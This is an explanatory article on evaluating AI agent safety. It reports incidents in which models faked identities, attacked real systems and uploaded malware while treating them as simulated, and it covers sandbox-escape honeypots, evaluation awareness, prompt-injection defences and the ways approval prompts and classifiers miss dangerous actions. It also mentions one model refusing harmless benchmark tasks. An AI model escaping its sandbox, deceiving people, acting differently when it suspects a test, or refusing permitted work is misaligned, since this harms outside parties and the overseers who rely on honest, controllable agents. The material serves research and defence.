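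On October 23, Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behavior in these runs. According to Infobae, Anthropic called the use of fake identities a severe form of dishonesty that it hadn't seen in any internal evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the model in simulated versions of the evaluation. It often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

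## How an agent's belief that it is being tested changes its behaviour

Mythos 5 attacked outside systems while its reasoning described them as simulated, and it is unclear how much that belief contributed to the attack. Evaluation awareness, an agent's suspicion or belief that it is being tested, can bias a safety test in either direction. The agent may behave better because it expects someone to read the log, or worse because it thinks the systems it acts on are not real.

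Suppose an agent suspects a test in a share q of its test runs and a share q′ of its real jobs. It does harm at a rate h₁ when it suspects a test and h₀ when it doesn't. If those two rates are the same in both settings, the test overstates the rate of harm in deployment by

(q − q′)(h₁ − h₀).

Suppose the customer-records agent suspects a test in 60% of test runs and 5% of real jobs. If suspicion lowers the chance that it deletes the customer table from 10% to 2%, the tester measures a deletion rate of 5.2%, but the rate in deployment is 9.6%. If suspicion raises the chance from 2% to 10%, the tester measures 6.8% and the rate in deployment is 2.4%.

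An agent that mistakes a live system for a test will do real damage at the higher rate seen in tests. Mythos 5 made this error when it uploaded malware to PyPI. Overstating the danger is therefore not necessarily safer than understating it.

### Detecting the suspicion

A tester can ask a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use, or can search the model's reasoning for statements that someone is testing its alignment. The tester can also search more broadly for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about oversight. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) uses all three methods.

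A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning the possibility while it works. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both models' ability and their propensity to tell evaluation from deployment. In its scenarios, the model is a research assistant in an AI company, where it could sabotage safety research.

The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model may be able to recognise real systems but rarely do so. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the systems as real for about 1% of its actions. Something in the long transcript, rather than a lack of knowledge, kept the model from drawing the right conclusion.

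A model's statements about its situation also depend on who it thinks will read them. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. The figure rose to 27% when the question included a promise that the answer would stay private. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity found signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence of unspoken doubt because the tools can produce false interpretations.

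Agents can also find out about a test from the environment, so removing the word "test" from a prompt evidently isn't enough to hide it. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

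### Evidence for each direction

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied how evaluation awareness affects covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. Models that take few covert actions in a test they can recognise could therefore take more in deployment. OpenAI adds that models sometimes reason about what an evaluator would like to see and, when misbehaving, whether anyone will catch them.

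Some of the evidence for the opposite effect, in which a model behaves worse because it believes it is in a simulation, comes from training. Anthropic reports that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable. In one episode, it had to buy a ticket but had no payment card of its own. It recognised that using a colleague's card might be financial misuse, but used it anyway, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox.

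The website in that episode was fake, so the model was right about its situation. Anthropic suspects that models learn to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because many of their training environments are simulated. Some of these tasks also had no legitimate solution because of flaws in the environment, and Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of them.

These two effects can both occur because models may differ in what they think a test rewards. A model that expects its conduct to be graded has a reason to behave well, while one that expects only its result to count has a reason to take shortcuts. Both models believe they are being tested, so a count of how often a model suspects a test can't distinguish them.

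### Changing one piece of evidence

To find out whether a belief caused an action, Anthropic reran parts of its incident transcripts. The method, called resampling, works like this:

1. Cut the transcript just before the action of interest.
2. Change one piece of evidence, such as a tool result that suggests the target is real.
3. Let the model continue from there many times. If it needs more than one turn, another model makes up the tool results.
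4. Have a grader model count how often the original model still takes the action.

Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The table gives the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company after each change.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Wrote, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
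| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are consistent with 48 reruns of each version. If that is the number, the first two totals differ by a single rerun, and the zero in the last row is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. The drop from 69% to 23% is too large to be due to chance.

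The registration record made no difference because Opus 4.7 had already recognized the company as real. When Anthropic asked, the model identified the company as real in 89% of answers, but it also claimed to be authorized in 75%. Without being asked, it questioned ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns. Making the environment more realistic would have taught a tester little about this model. It stopped only when the test included evidence about authorization.

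Mythos 5 responded differently. Anthropic added realistic technical details, such as genuine-looking security certificates, just before the model committed to uploading the malicious package. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took out-of-sandbox actions in about 45% of reruns with or without the added details.

Mythos 5 may not have cared much whether the target was real. In one rerun, it wrote that the package index looked real or like a very complete simulation, and went ahead regardless. Alternatively, the possibility that the target was simulated may have left it enough doubt to continue. A further experiment partly supports this second explanation. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never used the original route to upload the package, although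 in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. Strong evidence that the target was real had not stopped the model from using the original route, but the explicit statement did. In deployment, an agent will more often have such evidence than an explicit statement.

The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. It never stopped when the company name was fictitious. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a neutral opening, it stopped in 14% of reruns, and when the opening stated that the environment was real, it stopped every time.

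If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120. But if the same reasoning carried over from one set of ten to the next, the model might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Once a model has started on a course of action, it tends to continue. A reminder that only named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, in 55% with one turn in between, and in 40% with three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. This tendency also limits the method, because each rerun inherits everything the model did before the point where it restarts. Resampling can show what makes an agent change course partway through an attack, but not how often a fresh agent would begin one.

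Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it. This changed the model's behaviour more than most of the clues about whether the environment was real. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of losing its original target. It had apparently attacked its neighbours earlier partly because it had no acceptable way to stop.

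### A replica that really is simulated

To study whole runs, Anthropic recreated features of the incidents in a simulated environment. A language model served as an automated auditor, simulating the outside world and trying to draw out misconduct. The tested agent had to retrieve a flag that it couldn't reach within the stated scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code, faking an identity or breaking into someone else's system.

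In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates don't estimate how often the models would take such actions in ordinary work, because the auditor adapts to each model and every task is impossible as set. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in deployment.

Models that conclude the replica is simulated are correct. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it regarded the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. The models may have had good evidence for this conclusion, because a language model wrote the messages from the supposed humans, and the messages may have sounded machine-written.

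According to Anthropic, the newer models concluded less often that the environment was simulated, and did severe harm less often even when they had reached that conclusion. The second result is better evidence of improvement, because a model that less often concludes an environment is simulated may be weighing the evidence more carefully or may just be worse at recognising a simulation.

The harmful plan may also have come before the belief. A model that has already decided on an attack may then adopt the idea of a simulation to justify it. The harmful runs would contain the same statements as runs in which the belief came first. The resampling results for Mythos 5 give some support to this possibility, since changing the model's statements about reality hardly changed its actions.

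Anthropic also tested whether models would try to leave a simulated sandbox during ordinary programming and data work that they couldn't finish inside it. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows the older Sonnet 4.6 at 70%, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try. In a simplified replica of the attack on Hugging Face, none of the eight production models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained in environments that encouraged cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

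### Siren

The replicas simulate both the sandbox and the world outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) uses working sandboxes that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. The agent gets a routine task, and something that would help it finish lies outside the sandbox.

The test has more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The sandboxes range from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Each has a configuration mistake or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find, so the outcome depends mainly on whether the model chooses to leave. The tasks involve system administration, and some can't be completed inside the sandbox.

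The bait is an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. The prompt adds temptation, for instance by asking the agent to search thoroughly or by stressing urgency, but never authorizes it to leave. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that all of this runs inside a hardened outer sandbox that protects real systems.

O’Rahilly and Kaviani record three things, and the difference between them matters:

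- **Reached outside:** the agent looked at, accessed or tried to access something beyond the sandbox.
- **Used:** the agent made use of the bait.
- **Misaligned use:** the agent used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows.

In the customer-records task, listing the files on the host machine would count as reaching outside. Copying a harmless configuration setting from one of them would count as use, perhaps defensible if the instructions were vague. Logging in with an administrator's password found on the host would be misaligned use if the instructions had ruled out using other people's credentials.

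Four recent models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports misaligned use in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios for these models, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Some press reports confuse these two measures. For example, *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives 0.6–1.6% as the rate at which recent models tried to leave, understating that rate more than tenfold.

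None of these rates estimates how often agents misbehave at work, because Anthropic turned off the safeguards its products normally have and built the scenarios to tempt the models. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases about searching widely or about access may also have encouraged agents to reach outside the sandbox. An agent that searches widely because the user asked it to has made a different mistake from one that ignores a boundary it knows about.

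### Did suspicion make the Siren results look better?

The models that behaved best in Siren also mentioned most often that they might be in a test. The four recent models did so in 43–67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 the highest, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Infobae reports that Anthropic can't tell whether suspicion made the models more careful or whether training produced both the suspicion and the care.

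The published figures do limit how much voiced suspicion can explain. Suppose, as the worst case, that a recent model never misused the bait when it mentioned a test. All its misaligned use would then fall in the remaining scenarios, which made up at least 33% of the total. Its rate in those scenarios would be at most

1.6% / 0.33 ≈ 4.8%.

This is still far below Mythos 5's overall rate of 25.8%. The suspicion that models voiced can't explain most of the improvement, but unvoiced suspicion still could. The Mythos 5 incident is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

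Other experiments at Anthropic suggest the opposite. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* reports that Oscar O'Rahilly said Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. If that holds in Siren, the recent models' suspicion that they were being tested would have made them look worse than they are. Testers could settle this by running two versions of each scenario that differ only in how much the environment resembles a test.

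Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but says this isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result. According to Clubic, that model's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning.

### Telling the agent where the boundary is

O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested whether clear instructions keep agents inside the sandbox. They added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. The rules forbid the agent to read the host machine's files outside its workspace, use credentials unrelated to the task or send data to destinations that aren't allowed. They also require the agent to stop and say so if it needs access it doesn't have.

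With these instructions, models reached outside 68–96% less often. The recent models did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter, Clubic reports. Those figures imply that Mythos 5 had reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without the instructions. With them, it reached outside about as often as the recent models did without them.

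This fits the Opus 4.7 reruns, where an explicit prohibition worked but more evidence that the situation was real didn't. However, the Siren rules come at the start of a fresh task and may become less effective over a long run, as the scope reminders did with Mythos 5. Success in Siren therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will still follow the rules after a thousand actions.

Anthropic also gave the agents a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox, which lowered the rate at which they reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool let an agent see whether another model had already reported the weakness. With both tools, the recent models reached outside in 1.1–10% of scenarios. An agent that finds a weakness can then report it instead of exploiting it, much as the exit command gave the internal research model an acceptable way to give up.

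杨 reports that combining rules, reporting tools and auto mode (a product safeguard that checks commands before they run) cut misaligned use to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Even if the 1,700 scenarios were fully independent, the true rate for the five models at 0% could still be about 0.2%.

### Replaying real use

A tester can reuse situations from deployment instead of inventing a believable world. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes its last response and has a new model write a replacement. Graders look for unwanted behaviour in the new responses. After release, the company runs the same measurement on real traffic to check how well the test predicted the new model's behaviour.

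OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. Across the models it studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of around ten.

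*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested whether simulated deployment could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

GPT-5.2 also classified only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic, while it identified traditional test sets almost every time. In the formula at the start of this section, this makes q and q′ nearly equal, so the bias almost disappears, whichever way suspicion affects the model. But these percentages come from labels the model gave when asked, and it might still detect differences that the labels don't reflect.

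Replay is harder with agents because their responses include tool calls. OpenAI couldn't safely let a new model repeat old work on live systems, so it had another model simulate the tools' results. In a study of internal coding agents, OpenAI used 120,000 employee runs with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave. The simulator received the original run, the code repository as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only access to other services.

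These extra resources raised the share of simulated runs that a judge model mistook for real ones from 11.6% to 49.5%. A judge guessing at random would be fooled 50% of the time. As another check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misaligned behaviour that roughly matched the real ones.

Most of the error in OpenAI's forecasts came from imperfect simulation. Some came from changes in what people ask for, since users may give a better model more ambitious work. Evaluators outside the company don't have its recent traffic. When OpenAI tried its method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still useful for comparing models.

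### Irreversible actions under realistic conditions

Replay has a clear advantage in testing for rare disasters because real work supplies the scenarios, so nobody has to write them. Showing that an agent deletes tables in at most one in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 varied runs without a failure, and OpenAI had four times as many from its own employees. These runs can also contain dangers that a test designer wouldn't think of, such as a forgotten token in a repository.

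Even so, replay misses very rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. A serious irreversible action may well be that rare, so OpenAI recommends using replay alongside tests that deliberately create dangerous situations.

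The simulated tools also limit what a replay can show about the damage. Suppose the old model merged two records, but the new one deletes the customer table. The request to delete is good evidence of what the new model would do. But the simulator has to invent the result, so even a convincing result doesn't show whether the backup would have survived. OpenAI also replaces only one assistant response at a time, so the replay ends before a user can discover the loss and complain.

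Resampling suits the moment just before an irreversible action. A tester could cut off a transcript just before the agent deletes a table, state in one version that last night's backup is intact and in another that no backup exists, and count the deletions in each. If the counts are the same, the agent isn't considering whether the deletion can be undone. Anthropic's experiments varied whether the target was real and whether access was authorized, but not whether the damage would last. They also can't show how often an agent would reach such a moment in ordinary work.

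In Siren, the agent works in a running sandbox, so a destructive command can have a real effect on something disposable and the tester can inspect the result. However, its three measures concern the sandbox boundary, not how long the damage lasts. Using a stolen password to read a file and using it to wipe a server could both count as misaligned use. To distinguish the two, a tester would have to place recoverable and unrecoverable data outside the sandbox and compare what happens to each.

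Evaluation awareness complicates all of these tests, because an agent that suspects a test may also expect someone to reset the environment afterwards. Deleting the customer table would then seem harmless to it, even if the prompt says that no backup exists. An agent could be careless with data it expects to be restored and careful with a company's only copy, or the other way round, and testers can't tell which from a test the agent recognises.

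## Security restrictions and the work an agent can still do

Anthropic's rules, reporting tools and command checks together cut misaligned use almost to zero in Siren. An agent that refused every task would have scored just as well on that measure, so a company choosing restrictions also needs to know how much legitimate work its agent still finishes under them.

### Two scores instead of one

Suppose a tester runs the customer-records task many times with three configurations of the same agent: one with no tools, one with full rights, and one behind a program that checks each tool call. In some runs, a customer note contains a prompt injection with instructions to email the customer list to a stranger. The figures below are invented.

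| Measure | No tools | Full rights | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task utility: completes the task when there is no attack | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Utility under attack: completes the task and does nothing for the attacker | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Attack success rate: achieves the attacker's goal | 0% | 30% | 2% |
| Completion under policy: completes the task without breaking a company rule | 0% | 65% | 77% |
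| Wrongly blocked actions: share of harmless actions that the restriction stops | 100% | 0% | 3% |

The agent with no tools is the best of the three if judged only by attack success rate. It also breaks no company rules, so it would still be the best if judged by the number of violations.

The tester can compare the configurations fairly by plotting task utility against attack success rate. Working down from the highest utility, the tester keeps a configuration only if its attack success rate is lower than that of every configuration already kept. Those kept form the Pareto frontier, the set that no other configuration beats on both measures. The tester would exclude a fourth agent with 70% utility and a 5% attack success rate, because the checked agent does better on both. The agent with no tools stays on the frontier because no attack success rate can be below zero, so the company also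 has to set a minimum utility.

If the tester plots utility under attack instead, the checked agent beats the one with full rights on both utility and security. But the checked agent finishes more work overall only if attacks affect more than 40% of tasks. Below that rate, the company gives up some completed work in return for fewer leaked customer lists.

### How AgentDojo measures both

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test environment that many later studies of this trade-off use. It simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking, using 74 mock tools with stored state.

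Each of the 97 user tasks has a function that checks whether the agent completed it, using the agent's answer and the state before and after the run. Each attacker's goal has a similar function. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Banking, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 cases. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a judge model because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

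With no added defence, GPT-4o achieved the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases when the injected text addressed the model and the user by their correct names. Having the model choose its tools before it read any untrusted data lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. This defence often works because the user's task only requires reading, while the attacker needs the agent to send or change something. It fails when the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack, which was true in 17% of cases, or when the agent has to read something before it can know which tools it needs.

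Restrictions don't always reduce utility. Several of the defences increased it, presumably because they emphasised the user's instructions more. A detector that ended the run whenever it flagged a possible injection reduced utility, because it raised too many false alarms.

AgentDojo's attack success rate can overstate or understate the harm. *NOMOS* (2026) placed a gate in front of the tools and compared AgentDojo's verdicts with the calls that ran. For a Llama model on the Slack tasks, AgentDojo reported a 10.5% attack success rate, although no malicious call changed anything. Its scoring can count attempts as successes even when a gate stopped them, and some attackers' goals require only text in the agent's answer. But in nine of the same model's office cases, the agent made deletions that the attacker had ordered, and the score didn't count them.

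### Completion under policy

AgentDojo reports utility and attack success separately. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, combine usefulness and compliance in one figure, completion under policy:

CuP = (1/T) Σₜ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0].

T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of policy violations during that task. The bracketed term is 1 if there were no violations and 0 otherwise. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and so does one that completes every task but violates a policy each time.

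The benchmark has 375 tasks in three business web applications, with 3,057 rules. A rule might require the agent to ask before deleting a customer record or bar it from the financial reports. Three web agents, all running on GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of the tasks on average but only 15.0% without a violation, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one broken rule. These figures overstate the agents' reliability because each agent had three attempts at a task and needed only one success. Each agent completed between 2% and 5% of the tasks within the rules on all three attempts.

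Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the completion rate barely changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways of handling several constraints at once. But the drop may simply be because more rules give an agent more chances to break one. If the completion rate is 24.3% throughout, agents followed the single rule in about 75% of completed tasks. If they followed each of five independent rules at that rate, completion under policy would be about 5.8%, slightly below the observed 7.1%.

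A single score doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent WebVoyager kept to the rules in about 80% of the tasks it completed, the highest share of the three agents, but it completed only 12.8% of its tasks. Levy and colleagues say it did well on the rules because it seldom got far enough for them to apply. The score also counts a missing confirmation as being just as bad as a permanent deletion.

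These agents received the rules only as text. Enforcing them in software would prevent violations but might also leave more tasks unfinished.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, protects an agent from prompt injection by fixing its plan before it reads any untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the procedure:

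1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a program that lays out the steps of the task, and never sees the data that the tools return.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which can return an answer but can't call tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a security policy.

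For the customer-records task, the program might find likely duplicates, use the quarantined model to check whether each pair refers to the same person, merge the matches, and email the address on each merged record. A hidden instruction in a customer note can't add a step that emails a stranger, because the model that writes the program never reads the note.

The instruction could still cause the quarantined model to answer yes for two different people. The agent would then merge their records, a step already in the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this kind of influence "branch steering". It matters most if the program contains an irreversible step, such as deleting a record that the quarantined model classifies as worthless.

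*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL can block an email containing sensitive data even when a sandbox permits outgoing mail, because its interpreter tracks where the data came from.

The main drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any tool results. For their tests, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each tool's output to its description, so that the model could write a program to process results it hadn't seen. Some requests are hard to plan in advance. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice says, the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

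*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues found similar protection in October 2026 but a larger cost. They divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
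|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness most clearly on AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Those two models also had the least to gain from CaMeL's protection. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so on these figures CaMeL only made the model less useful. The researchers warn against that reading, because attacks tailored to a particular defence have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale testing. Ilia Shumailov, one of the paper's researchers, also helped to design CaMeL.

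All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In each case, an agent inserted text from an untrusted source into its instructions to a second agent, whose privileged model then treated the text as part of a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an extended version that passes instructions and data through separate channels. No attack succeeded against this version, but it lowered utility on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

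Claude Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised AgentDojo as a test of prompt injection. The paper reports 52 refusals out of 97, but they can't all have occurred in the runs without CaMeL, because the model completed 69.1% of the tasks in those runs. If the model did recognise the test, its measured utility may be too low, just as other test results can look too safe when a model recognises the test.

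### Progent

Progent lets the agent read data before it decides what to do, and restricts the calls it can make. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, which the agent should post to the user's Slack account. Progent works as follows:

1. From the user's request alone, a model writes a policy listing the permitted tools and arguments. At this point, the policy allows only a search for the email.
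2. A program checks each tool call against the policy. It applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.
3. After reading a result, the model may propose a new policy. Once it has seen the email, it proposes adding the tools for reading messages and posting to Slack.
4. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, compares the calls that the two policies allow.
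5. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone or something has to approve it.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the automatic route requires

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A proposal that drops ten permissions and adds one therefore still needs approval. Suppose one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. Forwarding would require a new permission to send email. Even if the instruction leads the model that writes the policies to propose that permission, the permission can't take effect without approval.

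With GPT-4o as the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and Shi and colleagues report that utility held up. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In the AgentDojo experiment, Progent approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user, so the 1.0% figure doesn't test the solver's guarantee. The protection must have come mostly from the policies the model wrote, and the first policy, without any updates, had already lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

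Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, so reviewing them wouldn't take much time. But the reviewer would have to distinguish the legitimate request to post on Slack from the malicious request to forward the inbox, since both expand the policy. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. In the customer-records task, it could restrict recipients to affected customers but couldn't detect whether a message contained another customer's address.

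Progent did much worse in a test by other researchers. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a shell, and tested them on five models. Neither produced a statistically significant reduction in attack success. Progent also lowered utility by 64–75% relative to the undefended agent on three of the four models with utility measurements. *INFUSE* limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. Progent may have done poorly because its rules depend on structured arguments, such as an email's recipient, and a shell command can hide that information inside a script.

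Even a sensible rule can stop legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) allowed a banking agent to pay only known payees. Task utility fell from 100% to 80% on both models because the rule blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. No attack had succeeded against either model without the rule, so the rule reduced utility without lowering the attack success rate. The test had only 20 attack cases per condition and evidently very few payment tasks, since one blocked payment lowered utility by 20 points.

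### Approval fatigue

Asking a person avoids this problem if the person pays attention. Before Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code, its programming agent, the agent asked by default for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. This doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests are probably harmless.

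Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

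The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer protecting a live customer database might be more careful.

Even a careful reviewer will catch less as attention falls. Suppose an agent makes one harmful request, which is equally likely to come at any point in a session. A reviewer like Anthropic's testers might catch it with probability

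c(k) = max(17 − 0.24(k − 1), 5) percent

if it is request number k. This starts at 17%, falls steadily to 5% at request 51 and stays there. A more careful reviewer might start at 90% and lose one percentage point per request until reaching 30%. Averaging over all positions gives the chance of catching the harmful request:

| Requests in the session | Reviewer like the testers | Careful reviewer |
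|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.5% | 88% |
| 16 | 15.2% | 82.5% |
| 100 | 8.1% | 48.3% |

The straight-line decline in attention is an assumption, but any steady loss would have a similar effect. Cutting the requests from 100 to 16 nearly doubles the chance of catching the harmful one, provided the reviewer still sees it.

People may also examine some kinds of request more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is inefficient rather than dangerous, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. In the customer-records task, one request to approve a list of 300 recipients would probably get more attention than 300 requests to approve one email each.

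### What Claude Code and Codex do

The reduction from 100 requests to 16 matches Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) announced two sandboxing features for Claude Code. The user sets limits on file and network access in advance, the operating system enforces them, and Claude can then run commands within those limits without asking each time.

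A harmful command still runs if it stays within the limits of Claude Code's built-in sandbox, and the user no longer gets a prompt to approve it first. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can leak any data it can read. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so companies that also want to restrict Claude Code's other tools have to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

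According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic added auto mode as a further option in March 2026. Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. The agent doesn't need the classifier's approval to read files or to edit files inside the project. For most other actions, a fast filter first checks the action, erring towards blocking. If the filter flags the action, the classifier checks it again with more reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

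Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Real excesses missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full system | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the wrong blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for real excesses could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't necessarily authorize a deletion.

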